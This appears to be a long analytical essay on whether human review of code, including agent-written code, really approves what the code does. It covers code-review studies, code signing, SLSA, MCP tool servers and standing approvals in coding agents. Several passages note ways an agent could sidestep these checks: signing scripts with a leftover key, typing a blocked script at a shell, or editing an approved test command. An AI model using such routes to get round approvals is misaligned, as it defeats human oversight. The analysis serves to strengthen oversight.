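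Analysis tools mostly ignore such features. According to the 2015 manifesto *In Defense of Soundiness*, a practical analyser may treat `eval` as doing nothing unless the analyser can work out the text in advance. A sound analyser would have to assume that `eval` can do anything, and would then have to warn about almost everything that follows. Its signatories knew of no sound tool that could handle whole industrial programs in a mainstream language. The manifesto proposes the word "soundy" for analyses that are sound except for a few features that experts know about, and asks researchers to state those exceptions openly. Similarly, SaSh follows `eval` only when it can determine the exact text.

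Static analysers' unsound assumptions may cause few missed errors in ordinary code. *An Experimental Evaluation of Deliberate Unsoundness in a Static Program Analyzer* tested Clousot, an analyser for Microsoft's .NET platform, on code from six open-source projects. Clousot analysed a third of the methods (small units of code) soundly. In the rest, it relied on assumptions that proved false in 2–26% of methods when the code ran. The researchers inspected those methods by hand and found no error that Clousot had missed because of a false assumption. But the code came from ordinary projects, and someone who wanted to hide an effect from a reviewer would presumably put it in code that the tools don't check.

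A clean report from an analyser usually covers the program but not any code it builds or loads later. LLM calls raise the same problem if the program executes the reply. A reviewer can still see `eval` in a script, ask why it is there and reject the script, which the analyser can't do.

### Source that comes with a proof

The strongest case for premise 2 is software whose developers have proved what it does. seL4 is a small operating-system kernel, the part of a system that controls memory and determines which program may use what. In 2009 its developers completed a proof that its roughly 9,000 lines of C code meet a precise specification of its behavior. A program called a proof assistant checked each step. The proof implies that the kernel never writes outside the memory it is supposed to use and never crashes from certain common C errors. Testing could not establish this for every input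 and every run, as the proof does.

The original proof assumed that the compiler (which turns source into machine code), the hardware and some hand-written low-level code all work correctly. A compiler's correctness can also be proved. CompCert, a compiler for C, comes with a proof that the machine instructions it generates behave as the source prescribes, provided the source contains no operations whose result the C language leaves undefined.

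A reviewer who accepts source together with such a proof can know that certain effects won't happen, as long as the assumptions hold. This is more than premise 2 needs for those effects. The reviewer can also skip most of the code, but has to read the specification and the assumptions carefully, because a correct proof of the wrong statement is no help.

It would not be hard to prove that a short clean-up script deletes nothing outside the folder called build-old. Such a proof would have prevented the Steam disaster, if Valve had stated the property for Steam's folder. But in the earlier case, where a colleague moves the only copy of the test data into build-old after the review, the script deletes the data and the proof remains correct. To rule this out, the specification would have to say which files matter to the project, and that changes from week to week.

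### Checking code that AI wrote

Everyday code rarely comes with proofs, so reviewers of AI-written programs mostly have to rely on tools that look for faults. *Broken by Default* (Blain and Noiseux, 2026) compared some of these tools. Blain and Noiseux gave seven language models 500 programming tasks in areas where mistakes tend to create security holes, then examined the resulting 3,500 programs with COBALT, an analyser made by the company they founded. COBALT reported at least one vulnerability in 55.8% of the programs.

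COBALT first searches the code for suspicious patterns and then, where it can, passes a formula to Z3, a solver that looks for values that make the formula true. In a typical case, a C program reserves memory for n four-byte integers. If the program calculates 4 × n in 32-bit arithmetic and n is 2³⁰ + 1, the result is too big and wraps around to 4. The program then reserves four bytes for a list of about a billion integers, and writing the list overwrites other data in memory. Z3 finds such an n, which proves that the formula has a solution.

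The comparison with other tools used an earlier and smaller set of 250 programs. Z3 had confirmed faults in 90 of them. Semgrep and Bandit, which search for patterns, caught two of the 90, and only because those programs also contained a function that Semgrep warns about for other reasons. CodeQL, a more sophisticated analyser owned by GitHub, caught none. Cppcheck and the Clang Static Analyzer found nothing in any of the 87 C programs. (The paper's abstract says that six tools together flag 7.6% of the programs, but this figure is for Semgrep and Bandit alone.)

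This is good evidence that a lack of warnings from the usual tools is little reason to think code is free of this kind of fault. It is weaker evidence that COBALT is better overall, because COBALT selected the 90 faults. It couldn't miss any of them, so the comparison can't show which faults it overlooks. Blain and Noiseux call their work formal verification, but they prove the opposite of what seL4's developers proved. A solution from Z3 shows that a fault is possible under the formula's assumptions, while the label "clean" only means that COBALT found nothing.

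Those assumptions matter too, because the same source is faulty on one machine and correct on another. On most current computers, C does this multiplication in 64 bits and 4 × n is correct, so some of the other tools may have been right not to report a fault. Blain and Noiseux did produce faults at run time in six of seven programs they picked, using tests they had written for the purpose. The models were mostly cheap or already old when the paper came out in April 2026, and newer ones may make fewer of these mistakes.

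Telling the models to write secure code barely helped in the smaller set, where the share of vulnerable programs fell from 64.8% to 60.8%. Blain and Noiseux also gave 89 of the faulty programs back to the models that had written them and asked for a security review. The models recognised 70 as vulnerable, far more than the conventional tools had caught. But the test included no safe programs, so a model that called every program vulnerable would have got a perfect score.

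## How much reviewers learn from reading code

According to Premise 3, a competent reviewer can tell from the source code what a program will do. Since at least the 1980s, researchers have studied how well people read code, usually by giving programmers code with known faults and counting how many of the faults they report.

This tests premise 3 only indirectly. A reviewer can understand that a program registers new users without noticing that it sometimes writes their passwords to a log file. Disputes about approval are mostly about effects a reviewer can miss, like the password logging, since nobody would question whether the reviewer had permitted the program to register users.

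### Early experiments

In 1987 Victor Basili and Richard Selby published an experiment in which 32 professional programmers and 42 advanced students used three methods to search small programs for faults. The first was to read the source, work out what each part does, combine the parts into a description of the whole program and compare that with the specification. The second was to test the program with inputs chosen from the specification. The third was to choose tests until every statement had run at least once. The professionals found more faults, and found them faster, by reading than by either kind of testing. Readers also best estimated what share of the faults they had found. Among the students, reading did no better than testing from the specification.

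This is good evidence for premise 3, at least for short programs and careful readers. Someone who works out a description of every part of a program before approving it probably knows what the program does. But few people review pull requests this way. The formal inspections that companies used from the 1970s had meetings and assigned roles, whereas a modern reviewer usually works alone, looking at the changed lines between other tasks and leaving comments.

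Most code review comments are not about what the program does. Mika Mäntylä and Casper Lassenius reported in 2009 that three quarters of the problems people found in 32 industrial and student reviews did not affect the software's visible behaviour, but concerned things like naming, structure and documentation. In 2013 Alberto Bacchelli and Christian Bird found that developers and managers at Microsoft named finding defects as their main reason for reviewing code, but only about one in seven of the review comments they classified was about a defect. A later classification by Beller and colleagues, summarised in *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto et al., 2026), found that about 15% of the changes that came out of reviews altered how the code functioned.

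These shares don't show that reviewers failed to understand the code. A reviewer who fully understands a program that works correctly has no comments to make on its behaviour, but may still object to a variable name.

Dan Gopstein and colleagues tested understanding more directly in 2017. They asked 73 participants to work out what tiny C programs would print. Some programs contained patterns the researchers suspected were confusing, and others did the same thing more plainly. In C, for example, a number that starts with a zero is in base eight, so a program that prints the number 013 shows "11". Participants made significantly more mistakes on the programs with the confusing patterns. Competent people misjudged what these programs would print, even though each was only a few lines long and its source fully determined the output.

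Security faults are harder to find, because the reviewer has to imagine what a hostile user might do. In a 2013 study, Anne Edmundson and colleagues hired 30 developers to review a small web application with known security holes. None of them found all the holes, and more experienced reviewers weren't reliably better.

### Reviewers find what they look for

Two later experiments help explain why reviewers miss things. Braz, Fregnan and colleagues (2021), in *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, asked 146 people, most of them working software developers, to review a change of about 140 lines to a Java program that manages employees' holidays. The researchers told participants only that they wanted to improve code review. They had planted one security flaw that reviewers could find from the lines on the screen.

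There were two versions of the flaw, and each participant got one of them at random:

- **SQL injection.** The program takes an employee number that a user has entered and pastes it into a database query. Someone who enters a carefully chosen piece of text instead of a number can change the meaning of the query so that it matches every employee. This is a textbook attack that most programmers have heard of.
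- **An unchecked quantity.** The program accepts a whole number from the user without checking its range, and a negative number benefits the user in a way nobody intended. (A request for minus five days of holiday might add five days to the balance, for example.)

Of the 80 people given the SQL injection, 52 found it, but only 14 of the 66 given the unchecked quantity found that flaw. Both flaws occur because the program trusts what a user types, and programmers can fix both by checking the input.

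The people who missed the unchecked quantity read with about as much care as the others, but they didn't recognise what they saw. The researchers had also planted an ordinary bug that appears only in a rare case, and about half of each group found it (39 of 80 and 37 of 66).

After the first review, the researchers told participants that the change contained a vulnerability, without saying what kind, and invited those who had missed it to look again. Another 13 people found the SQL injection and another 7 found the unchecked quantity. Sixty people still missed the flaw even though they knew there was one, 15 of them the SQL injection and 45 the unchecked quantity. Some of them had found the ordinary bug and taken it for the vulnerability. One person who succeeded on the second attempt said they had at first been "looking mainly for good programming practices".

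Everyone who had missed the flaw got the same warning, so it is hard to separate the effect of the warning from the effect of a second look. Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022), in *Less is More*, addressed this by giving randomly chosen groups different instructions before a single review. The 150 participants read 160 lines of Java that register users for a web service. The code had two flaws. It wrote the user's email address and unencrypted password to a log if a database error occurred, and it scrambled stored passwords with MD5, an old method that attackers can now break quickly.

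| Instructions before the review | Participants | Found the password in the log | Found the use of MD5 |
| :- | -: | -: | -: |
| Review the code | 33 | 1 | 7 |
| Look for security problems | 41 | 19 | 25 |
| The same, with a 22-item security checklist | 35 | 16 | 20 |
| The same, with a seven-item checklist fitted to this code | 41 | 19 | 28 |

Asking participants to look for security problems greatly increased how many they found. Those who weren't asked made 8 of 66 possible finds (12%), while those who were asked but had no checklist made 44 of 82 (54%). The paper says "eight times more likely", but this is a ratio of odds, not probabilities. The checklists brought no significant further improvement, even though the shorter one contained only items relevant to this code and its flaws. Of the 41 participants given that list, 22 still missed the password in the log.

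Only one person found the logged password without being asked about security, and that person works at a bank that emails its staff warnings about exactly this mistake. Others said they had been thinking about structure or readability. Three said it wasn't their responsibility to notice the use of MD5, and one of them assumed "there would be some separate security assessment". In a real project, the people responsible for that assessment might assume the reviewer had checked.

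An approval therefore covers only the questions the reviewer had in mind. A maintainer who reads version B of the issue script may check that the loop covers every open issue and that the script is easy to maintain, then approve it without considering what a subagent with a shell could delete. We can hardly say that this maintainer knows what the script may do and accepts it. The author could ask a narrower question in the pull request, such as "Is it all right for this to run shell commands on the machine that holds the test data?" Braz and colleagues' results suggest that this would work much better than a general request for review, though far from perfectly.

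The experiments probably make reviewers look somewhat worse than they are. Participants were volunteers who reviewed unfamiliar code for a five-dollar donation to charity. They couldn't ask the author questions and faced no consequences for missing something. Real projects may also have several reviewers. Research on real projects is more mixed, according to the 2021 paper's survey of earlier work. Thompson and Wagner studied more than three thousand open-source projects and concluded that code review reduces security bugs. Meneely and colleagues found no such benefit from more reviews and reviewers in Chromium, the project behind Google's browser. Di Biase and colleagues found that only about 1% of Chromium review comments concerned possible security flaws.

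Defenders of premise 3 can also point out that it is about *competent* reviewers. While preparing the second experiment, Braz and colleagues showed the code to two professional security engineers, and both found both flaws. Perhaps the participants who missed them weren't competent to review that code. That would save the premise, but the argument from source to behaviour would no longer apply to most of the approvals that people actually give. About 70% of the participants had at least three years of professional experience and 65% reviewed code every day, so they are the kind of people who approve changes in most companies.

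### Does it matter who reviewers think wrote the code?

Reviewers might read code more carefully if they know a model wrote it, or they might trust it too much. Khojah and colleagues tested this by using a camera to track where 32 practitioners from 20 software organisations looked during review. Each person reviewed four Python files of about 77 lines, with up to ten minutes per file. Labels marked some passages as the work of "CodeForgeAI", a fictional tool, and showed the prompt that had supposedly produced them.

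The code came from two open-source projects as they stood before October 2021, so people had written all of it. The researchers then added some faults. They rotated the labels so that some participants saw a passage with a label and others saw it without one. Since the code was identical, any difference in how people read it must come from the label.

Participants spent longer looking at passages labelled as AI-written, up to 60% longer for more complex code. But the distance their eyes jumped between one point and the next hardly changed. Khojah and colleagues use this distance to measure thoroughness, because short jumps suggest close reading and long ones suggest skimming. By that measure, participants did not read the supposedly AI-written code more closely. Twenty of the 32 said the label had not changed what they looked for. Fourteen used the prompt in their review, either as background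 or as a requirement to check the code against.

The researchers didn't measure how many of the planted faults people found, so it's unclear whether the extra time helped. Earlier eye-tracking results are mixed. Chandrika and colleagues found that people who looked longer at faulty code found more faults, but Park and colleagues found that people took about as long to review incorrect code as correct code, which suggests that mistakes alone don't slow readers down.

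Labeling a patch as machine-written can also draw attention away from the source code. Bertram and colleagues found that when reviewers believed a patch came from a machine, they looked less at the code and more at the tests. That may well be a sensible way to find out whether the patch works, but it counts against premise 3, which is about what a reviewer can tell from the source.

A reviewer who checks code against the prompt learns whether the code does what somebody asked for, but the person who wrote the prompt may not have thought about side effects either.

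In public projects, agents often review agent-written code, either alone or alongside people. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) compared agent-written and human-written pull requests within the same repositories. Among agent-written pull requests with any recorded review, humans alone reviewed 8%, humans and agents both reviewed 34%, and agents alone reviewed 58%. The humans-only share was 25% for human-written pull requests. About a quarter of people's comments on agent-written pull requests were commands to an agent, compared with less than 2% on human-written ones.

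About 29% of the agent-written pull requests had no recorded review. Including those reviewed only by agents, roughly 70% had no recorded human review. Agarwal and colleagues report a much lower figure, 14%, for merged agent-written changes in early 2026. The two teams may have sampled different projects and periods, and they may define a review differently. A maintainer can also read a change closely and merge it without leaving a comment, as Duma and colleagues acknowledge.

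### Reviewing twice as much code

Reviewers in experiments with planted flaws have one change to read and plenty of time, but at work the amount of code to review has risen sharply since agents began to write it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) follows one company through this increase. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told several hundred engineers to use AI to double the number of pull requests they merged per person within a year. The study covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

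The company reached its target in the tenth month. By then it was producing about three times as many pull requests as in early 2025, partly because it had more active developers. The number of reviewers had grown by only half, so each had about twice as many changes to review.

Much of the extra work went to automated reviewers. The share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. The share on which a human reviewer wrote a comment also fell, from about 39% to 21%. The typical reviewer still commented on about three changes a month, but approved roughly twice as many as before without commenting. Reviewers would presumably have commented on more changes if they had read every one as carefully as before, although a reviewer can read a change carefully and still approve it without comment.

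The share of merged changes that somebody later reverted, meaning undid, did not rise. It even fell slightly.

Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, compared companies that adopted AI tools at different times, using records from a firm that sells analytics on engineering teams. In the August 2026 version, which covers 718 companies, coding agents increased pull requests by 23% and lines of code by 30%. The number of finished tasks barely changed, and the data rule out an increase of more than 12%. Chen and Stratton attribute this gap to code review. After companies adopted agents, reviews took longer and drew more comments, and reviewers sent back a larger share of changes for revision.

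Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, found an even wider gap among more than 100,000 developers on GitHub. Successive generations of AI tools raised coding activity by 180% but releases by only 30%. The researchers attribute the difference to human bottlenecks in production.

Chen and Stratton revised their paper in November, using newer data from 655 companies. Woodruff (2026), in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*, reports that in this version, the time from submitting a change to its approval rose by 56% after companies adopted agents, and comments per change rose by 39%. The number of bug reports per developer did not change significantly. People who already knew the code did 83% of the reviews, compared with the 17% expected if companies assigned reviewers at random. Knowing the code gave them an advantage over the participants in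 Braz and colleagues' experiments, who had never seen the code before.

A few days earlier, Woodruff had published an essay arguing that most teams respond to the growing volume of code by approving it without really reviewing it. Woodruff withdrew this claim after reading the study, because the typical company in it seems to read code more closely. The study also supports premise 3, since reviewers who merely clicked "approve" would not have slowed anything down.

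Both sets of results can be accurate. Chen and Stratton's are averages over many companies, most of which presumably had no explicit target for merged pull requests. The company that He and colleagues studied had such a target and no limits on spending on AI tools, and late in the period it began to approve some changes automatically. Even there, AI-written changes took about 20% longer than others to get from the first human review to the merge, and they drew slightly more human comments after adjusting for the size of the change. Reviewers there did engage with AI-written code, but fewer changes reached them.

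Companies also have a strong reason to move towards the second picture. Woodruff, Chen and Stratton's model predicts that software output will rise by 58% by 2031 if review keeps its current pace, and by 341% if review speeds up as fast as coding. A company could pursue that gain with smaller changes and better tests, which would help reviewers understand more, or it could let more changes through without human review. The average time to approval falls in both cases, so you couldn't tell from that figure alone which the company had done.

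In a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders by the publication LeadDev, 82% said that developers still review most or all AI-written code by hand before merging it. But 58% said they understand the code's intent and not every detail, and another 11% mostly check that it runs and passes its tests. Only 18% said that reviewers regularly have enough context to judge how a change affects the wider system and how much it could break. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) notes that the survey's sponsor, CodeRabbit, sells AI code review. CodeRabbit benefits if people think human reviewers can't cope, so the exact percentages deserve some suspicion. Still, the respondents were admitting something unflattering about their own work and had no obvious reason to exaggerate it.

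Premise 3 requires reviewers to understand much more than the code's intent. Whoever reviewed Steam's script surely understood its intent, but also needed to know what it would do if it couldn't find its own folder.

The same survey asked who is accountable when one agent writes the code, another reviews it and an automated system merges it. The most common answer, at 48%, was the person who requested the change, while only 14% chose the person who approved it. Most respondents apparently wanted to hold a person responsible even though nobody needs to have read the code in this scenario.

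Reviewers are also changing what they look for. For *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), Newman, Bird and colleagues interviewed 24 developers at a large multinational software company and surveyed 2,590 more. Of those who answered the relevant questions, 71% said their reviews had shifted towards higher-level concerns such as design and intent, and 14% disagreed. More than half said they now put more effort into checking that a change addresses the right problem. Some interviewees were happy to leave low-level mistakes to AI reviewers and think about design instead. Others described too many large changes, submitted with too little care. The survey's response rate was 9%, so people with strong feelings about review may be over-represented.

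Shifting attention towards design may well be the best use of a reviewer's time. But if reviewers find what they look for, approval from a reviewer who concentrated on whether the team should build something gives good assurance about that, and less about which files the program touches when a setting is missing.

### Reasons not to be alarmed

Many programmers would reply that it's unfair to call code review a failure because reviewers miss planted security flaws, since finding defects is only one of its purposes. Newman and colleagues list its usual goals as finding defects, improving code, passing on knowledge, keeping the team aware of changes and sharing ownership of the code. A review that finds no faults can still achieve most of these.

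That is a good defence of code review, but it only weakly supports premise 3, because a team can have excellent reasons to review every change even if reviewers often can't tell what the code will do. Some of the other benefits support the premise indirectly, since a reviewer who has learned how a system works will understand the next change better. But that benefit may be shrinking in at least one respect. Half of the developers who answered Newman and colleagues' question said review had become less valuable for learning new approaches to coding, while 28% disagreed.

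The steady revert rate is a better reply. If reviewers had missed many more serious faults as their workload doubled, we would expect developers to have reverted more changes, but at He and colleagues' company they didn't. Developers there were also no more likely to start a bug fix than a new feature in the two weeks after an AI-written change. These results, along with Chen and Stratton's finding on bug reports across hundreds of companies, are evidence against the idea that thinner or slower review has led to a sudden collapse in quality.

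These studies can't rule out slower or rarer damage. He and colleagues warn that their measures miss production incidents, poor maintainability and defects that nobody has traced back to a change. Reverts also make up a smaller share of changes when the total grows quickly, which could hide a rise in some kinds of failure. Woodruff notes that Chen and Stratton have no data on incidents either, and that companies that pay for engineering analytics may be more disciplined than most.

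If quality really did stay the same, though, that would be evidence that the code was mostly fine, perhaps because the models write good code or because automated reviewers and tests catch many of the mistakes. It wouldn't show that the people who approved the code knew what it would do. At He and colleagues' company, nearly a third of pull requests had no recorded human review by the end, and the revert rate looked much the same as when people reviewed nearly all of them. If that rate is a fair measure of quality, it suggests that code can work well without a human reviewer who understands it, which doesn't support premise 3.

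## What a signature or a saved approval attests

Premise 4, that what runs is what the reviewer read, can easily be false. A colleague can edit the issue script after Monday's review, and on Friday the maintainer will find a file with the same name in the same place. Software publishers have long signed their code to deal with this problem. Makers of coding agents face a version of it when they decide how long a user's approval should last.

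### How code signing works

A signature ties the contents of a file to whoever holds a secret key. Microsoft's *Introduction to Code Signing* describes the steps for Authenticode, the signature format for Windows programs:

1. The signer's software computes a *hash* of the code, a short string calculated from its contents. Changing a single character produces a different hash.
2. The software encrypts the hash with the signer's private key. The result is the signature, which travels with the file.
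3. A certificate travels with it too. In the certificate, a certification authority confirms that the matching public key belongs to a particular company or person.
4. Before loading the file, the user's computer computes the hash again, decrypts the signed hash with the public key and compares the two. It also checks that the certificate leads back to an authority it trusts and that nobody has revoked it.
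5. If something doesn't match, the computer can refuse to run the file.

The signer can also have an independent server record the time, so that the signature remains valid after the certificate expires.

A valid signature shows that the signed code hasn't changed, that someone with a certain key signed it, and possibly when. It doesn't cover the inputs, the environment, any code that the program downloads, or the model behind an LLM call. If Valve had signed the Steam script, the signature would have been valid on keyvin's computer, and the script would still have deleted his files.

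None of these steps involves a reviewer. *Protecting Software Integrity Through Code Signing* (Cooper, Feldman and Witte, 2018), a bulletin from the US standards agency NIST, describes a signer who checks that a developer is authorized to request a signature. The signer may also check that the code is trustworthy, but the signature looks the same either way.

Microsoft's page on signing PowerShell scripts, *about_Signing*, tells people to examine each command before they sign. The page's sample script signs any file it is given. Microsoft also warns that malicious programs might use a key left on the machine to sign scripts on the owner's behalf. An agent with shell access could presumably do the same, and nobody could distinguish its signature from one made after a careful review.

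Validly signed software has carried harmful code, and Microsoft (2013) cautioned that a valid signature doesn't guarantee that software is safe to run.

Signing makes it easier to hold someone responsible. Microsoft's proposed criteria for certificates required publishers to pledge not to distribute software that they knew, or should have known, would harm a user's computer. The words "should have known" resemble the extra assumption needed between premises 3 and 5, which treats reviewers who could have known as if they did. But in the pledge, those words determine who is to blame, not what the software is permitted to do.

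### When approved scripts get more power

PowerShell's *execution policies* determine which scripts it will load. Under the AllSigned policy, every script needs a signature from a publisher the user trusts. Under RemoteSigned, only scripts from the internet need a signature, so a script that an agent writes on the user's computer runs without one.

Microsoft notes that PowerShell's execution policy "isn't a security system that restricts user actions". A user who can't run a script can type its contents at the command line, and so can an agent with a shell. Microsoft (2008) explained that AllSigned is meant to stop an attacker from running scripts that the user doesn't approve. The Windows account limits the user by controlling which files that person can open. The policy therefore certifies a script's origin and determines whether PowerShell will load it, while the account limits what the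 script can do.

App Control for Business, which lets administrators decide what software may run on an organisation's computers, goes further. According to Microsoft's *How App Control works with PowerShell*, a script that the policy approves can use the full PowerShell language, with a few restrictions. PowerShell either blocks other scripts or runs them in a constrained mode that prevents them from, for example, compiling and loading arbitrary code. Administrators can approve scripts by signature or by hash, as Microsoft's *PowerShell Constrained Language mode and the Dot-Source Operator* (2018) describes. The policy enforces the result of a review if administrators list the hash of a script they have read, but only the script's origin if they list a publisher.

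This is the clearest case of approved source code getting wider powers when it runs, and someone who holds the broad view could cite it as a working example. But most of the extra powers are programming techniques, and approval doesn't let a script exceed the rights of the user's account. Microsoft says that in constrained mode the standard Windows commands remain "fully functional", with some exceptions. An unapproved script running in this mode can therefore still delete a folder if the account has the right to delete it.

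The approval doesn't cover everything that an approved script executes, either. If the script uses `New-Module` to turn a block of code into a module during the run, PowerShell runs that block in constrained mode, to prevent anyone from injecting code into a trusted script. This is close to the limited view, because PowerShell allows the full language for the approved text but not for a block that might have come from elsewhere.

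### Apple's notarization

Apple requires developers who distribute Mac software outside its App Store to submit most of it for *notarization*. An automated service scans the software for malicious content and checks its signature. If it finds no problem, it issues a ticket, which the Mac checks for when the user first installs or opens the software. Apple's *Notarizing macOS software before distribution* says that notarization "is not App Review", the process that apps go through for the App Store. Notarization certifies the software's origin and the result of the scan, but not that anyone has judged what the software is for or that it behaves as its developer describes.

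Apple also requires notarized apps to use a "hardened runtime", which makes them declare certain powers, such as access to the user's contacts. A reviewer could read these declarations as limits on what the app may do, but plug-ins inherit the powers of the app that loads them. If a user adds a plug-in a year later, it gets powers that the developer declared before the plug-in existed.

If somebody steals a developer's signing key and distributes unauthorised versions, the developer can ask Apple to revoke the tickets for those versions.

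### From the reviewed source to the finished program

Reviewers read source code, but many users receive a package that a build system has made from it. A signature on the package doesn't show which source was used. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), an industry standard, addresses this with *provenance*, a record of what source a build system used and how it produced the package. SLSA aims to let people assume that a review of the source still applies to the finished program, and that assumption is almost exactly premise 4.

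Version 1.2 of the standard added a "source track", which covers the source itself (SLSA, 2025). At level 4, the highest, SLSA's *Source* requires two trusted people to agree to every change on a protected branch. They have to approve the final revision, including any edits made during the review. Their approval applies only in its context, typically one branch of one repository, so a reviewed script needs a new review if someone copies it into another repository.

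Level 4 thus certifies that a review took place. The reviewers mostly decide what to look for, because the standard only recommends, with the word "should", that reviews cover security-relevant properties. Two people who both read for style could therefore satisfy the requirement, which matters a good deal given Braz and colleagues' experiments.

The standard defines a trusted person as a human, so an agent can't be one of the two people it requires. If an agent submits the issue script under its own identity, two people must review it. If the maintainer submits the agent's script, one other person is enough. Organisations may exempt a "trusted robot", provided nobody can unilaterally influence its identity or code. It is unclear how this exemption applies to an agent whose code is well protected but whose behaviour depends on issues written by strangers.

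SLSA does not cover code quality, producers who intentionally make malicious software, or the security of a package's dependencies (the other packages it uses), which have their own levels. One of its principles is to trust code rather than individuals, because code is "static and analyzable". Version B's text is static and can be analysed, but the analysis would not show what the subagent it starts will do.

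A related framework, in-toto, can cover every step from writing a program to delivering it. CNCF (2025), the foundation that hosts in-toto, gave the framework its highest maturity rating in April 2025. According to CNCF's *in-toto security self-assessment*, the project owner signs a *layout*, which lists the steps and who may carry out each one. Whoever performs a step then signs a record of it, including the command and the files involved, according to in-toto.

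A layout for the issue script could require that an agent writes it, a named maintainer reviews it and a build server packages it. Anyone could then check that the packaged file is the one the maintainer signed off. Since in-toto records also cover other kinds of steps, the layout could include a test run. The test would provide some evidence of how the script behaves, at least on the test's inputs and in its environment.

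### Signed skills and tool servers

Several recent schemes apply these methods to agents. A *skill* is a folder of instructions, scripts and reference files that an agent can load for a certain kind of task. NVIDIA signs the whole folder, so a strict check fails if anyone changes or adds a file. The signature therefore also covers the instructions the agent will read, although it can't determine what a model will do after reading them. NVIDIA's *Verify Signed Agent Skills* says that "Signing does not prove a skill is safe" and recommends checking the signature again after any local change.

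Signing is the last stage of the process described in NVIDIA's *A Trust Pipeline for Agent Skills*. A scanner first checks the skill for risky content. Agents then attempt tasks in a sandbox (an isolated test environment), both with and without the skill. These tests examine behaviour, but mainly to measure whether the skill improves the agents' work. A skill could improve performance on every test task and still do harm on an untested one.

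Metere (2026), in *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts*, argues that software should treat a skill as untrusted code until someone has verified it, whoever signed it. In Metere's scheme, the level of verification helps determine when a person must confirm an action. Without any verification, a person would have to confirm every irreversible action, and Metere expects that people would start rubber-stamping them. As with App Control, approving the source has an effect at run time, in this case fewer interruptions. Metere works for Enclawed, a company whose name also appears in the next proposal.

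Agents often reach outside services through *tool servers*, programs that offer functions such as searching a calendar. Many of these servers use a standard called the Model Context Protocol (MCP). *Attested Tool-Server Admission* (2026) proposes an extension to MCP in which a server presents a signed statement of its publisher, version and clearance level. Under the proposal, admitting a server "MUST NOT be read as authorizing all its tools". This rule applies the separate view, since admitting the server leaves open what an agent may do with it.

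*Signed, Sealed, Leaked* (2026) similarly points out that a signature on a tool release proves where the code came from, but not how it will treat the data it receives. A server can also change after a user approves it. According to *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of security threats, MCP has no built-in way to detect this. The catalogue recommends storing hashes of the approved tool definitions.

Microsoft combines signatures with limits on what code can do when it runs. According to Microsoft's *Preparing for what's next* (2025), Windows' registry of tool servers by default lists only servers that are signed, declare the capabilities they need and can run under containment. Microsoft says contained servers run in a separate Windows session under a separate account. The signature shows who published the server and lets Microsoft revoke it later, while the separate account limits the damage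 if the code is bad.

### "Don't ask again"

A program that an agent writes on the user's own machine usually has no outside publisher to sign it. Instead, the product prompts the user for approval and often offers to save the answer. A saved answer is a *standing approval*, which is given once and lets later runs or actions go ahead without another prompt.

In *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, Amazon Web Services (AWS) points out that saved approvals move human judgment from the time of each action to the time the approval is granted. AWS considers them useful for routine operations, but advises developers to tie each one to a specific command, parameter shape (the form its inputs may take) or resource, and to make sure someone can audit and revoke it. High-risk operations should be ineligible or need periodic reconfirmation. AWS advises against approving all future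 operations of some type without such limits, because this would "effectively remove human oversight from an entire class of operations".

Claude Code partly fits this advice. The "don't ask again" option for named workflows applies only within the current project, and Anthropic doesn't offer it for a script Claude has just written for the current task. That seems right, since a user who approves a one-off script has only one run in mind.

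Other standing approvals in Claude Code are much wider. The permission rule `Workflow` approves every workflow, and the first "Yes" in auto mode has much the same effect. These approvals seem too broad by AWS's standard, although they cover only launching a workflow, not what its subagents do.

Claude Code can also save approvals for shell commands, but it offers to save a rule only when the prompt can show everything the rule would allow. For example, when Claude is about to run `npm test`, which starts a JavaScript project's tests, the prompt shows the rule `npm test *`, where the star stands for any further text, and the user can choose not to be asked again about commands that match it.

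But `npm test` runs whatever command the project's settings list under "test", and an agent with permission to edit the project can change that command or the tests themselves. A user who accepts the rule has approved a command whose effects may be different next week, which is much less definite than approving a program they have read.

Some rules also allow more than their wording suggests. `devbox run` starts other commands, so a rule for `devbox run *` would also approve a deletion command run through it. Claude Code prevents some of these surprises. For example, a general rule for `find`, which searches for files, doesn't approve the option that deletes the files it finds.

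### Approving a name or approving a hash

Suppose the maintainer saves version A as a workflow called "triage" and chooses not to be asked again. A few weeks later, a colleague who wants more than labels edits the file to send each issue to a subagent with a shell. The workflow is still called "triage", but the file now contains version B. If the saved approval applies to the name, as the option's wording suggests, version B will launch without a prompt.

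The name can also come to refer to a different file. When a project workflow and a user's personal workflow have the same name, Claude Code runs the project's. A user who approved a personal workflow called "triage" might therefore later run a different "triage" that a colleague added to the repository.

An approval tied to the file's hash would lapse as soon as the colleague saved the edit. SLSA similarly distinguishes a *named reference*, such as the branch "main", which can move to new content, from a *revision*, a fixed snapshot with its own identifier. Copilot's approvals on GitHub apply to a revision, since they lapse when someone pushes new commits. PowerShell's "Always run" option instead covers everything that a certain publisher signs.

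| The approval is tied to | Someone edits the script | Someone only renames it | The same publisher signs a new script |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Its name | Still applies | Lapses | Applies only if the new script takes over the name |
| Its hash | Lapses | Still applies | Doesn't apply |
| Its publisher | Lapses until the publisher signs the edited version | Still applies | Applies |

A hash is the best fit for premise 4, but it is inconvenient. Correcting a typo in a comment cancels the approval, just as adding a subagent does. If a team changes its script every day, its members will see a prompt every day and may stop reading it. A product could make review easier by showing only what changed since the last approval, as a pull request does.

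The hash also has to cover enough files. If version A's `ask_model` function is in a separate file, someone can edit that file and change what the script does without changing the script's own hash. NVIDIA's method of signing a whole folder would detect that edit, but not a change in a package the script downloads when it starts.

A team can make premise 4 true for a script and all the code it loads by hashing them together and checking the hash before every run. This is very useful for version A, because the limit to four labels then holds for every later run. For version B, the check keeps little fixed beyond each subagent's starting instruction.

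## What an LLM call adds to a reviewed program

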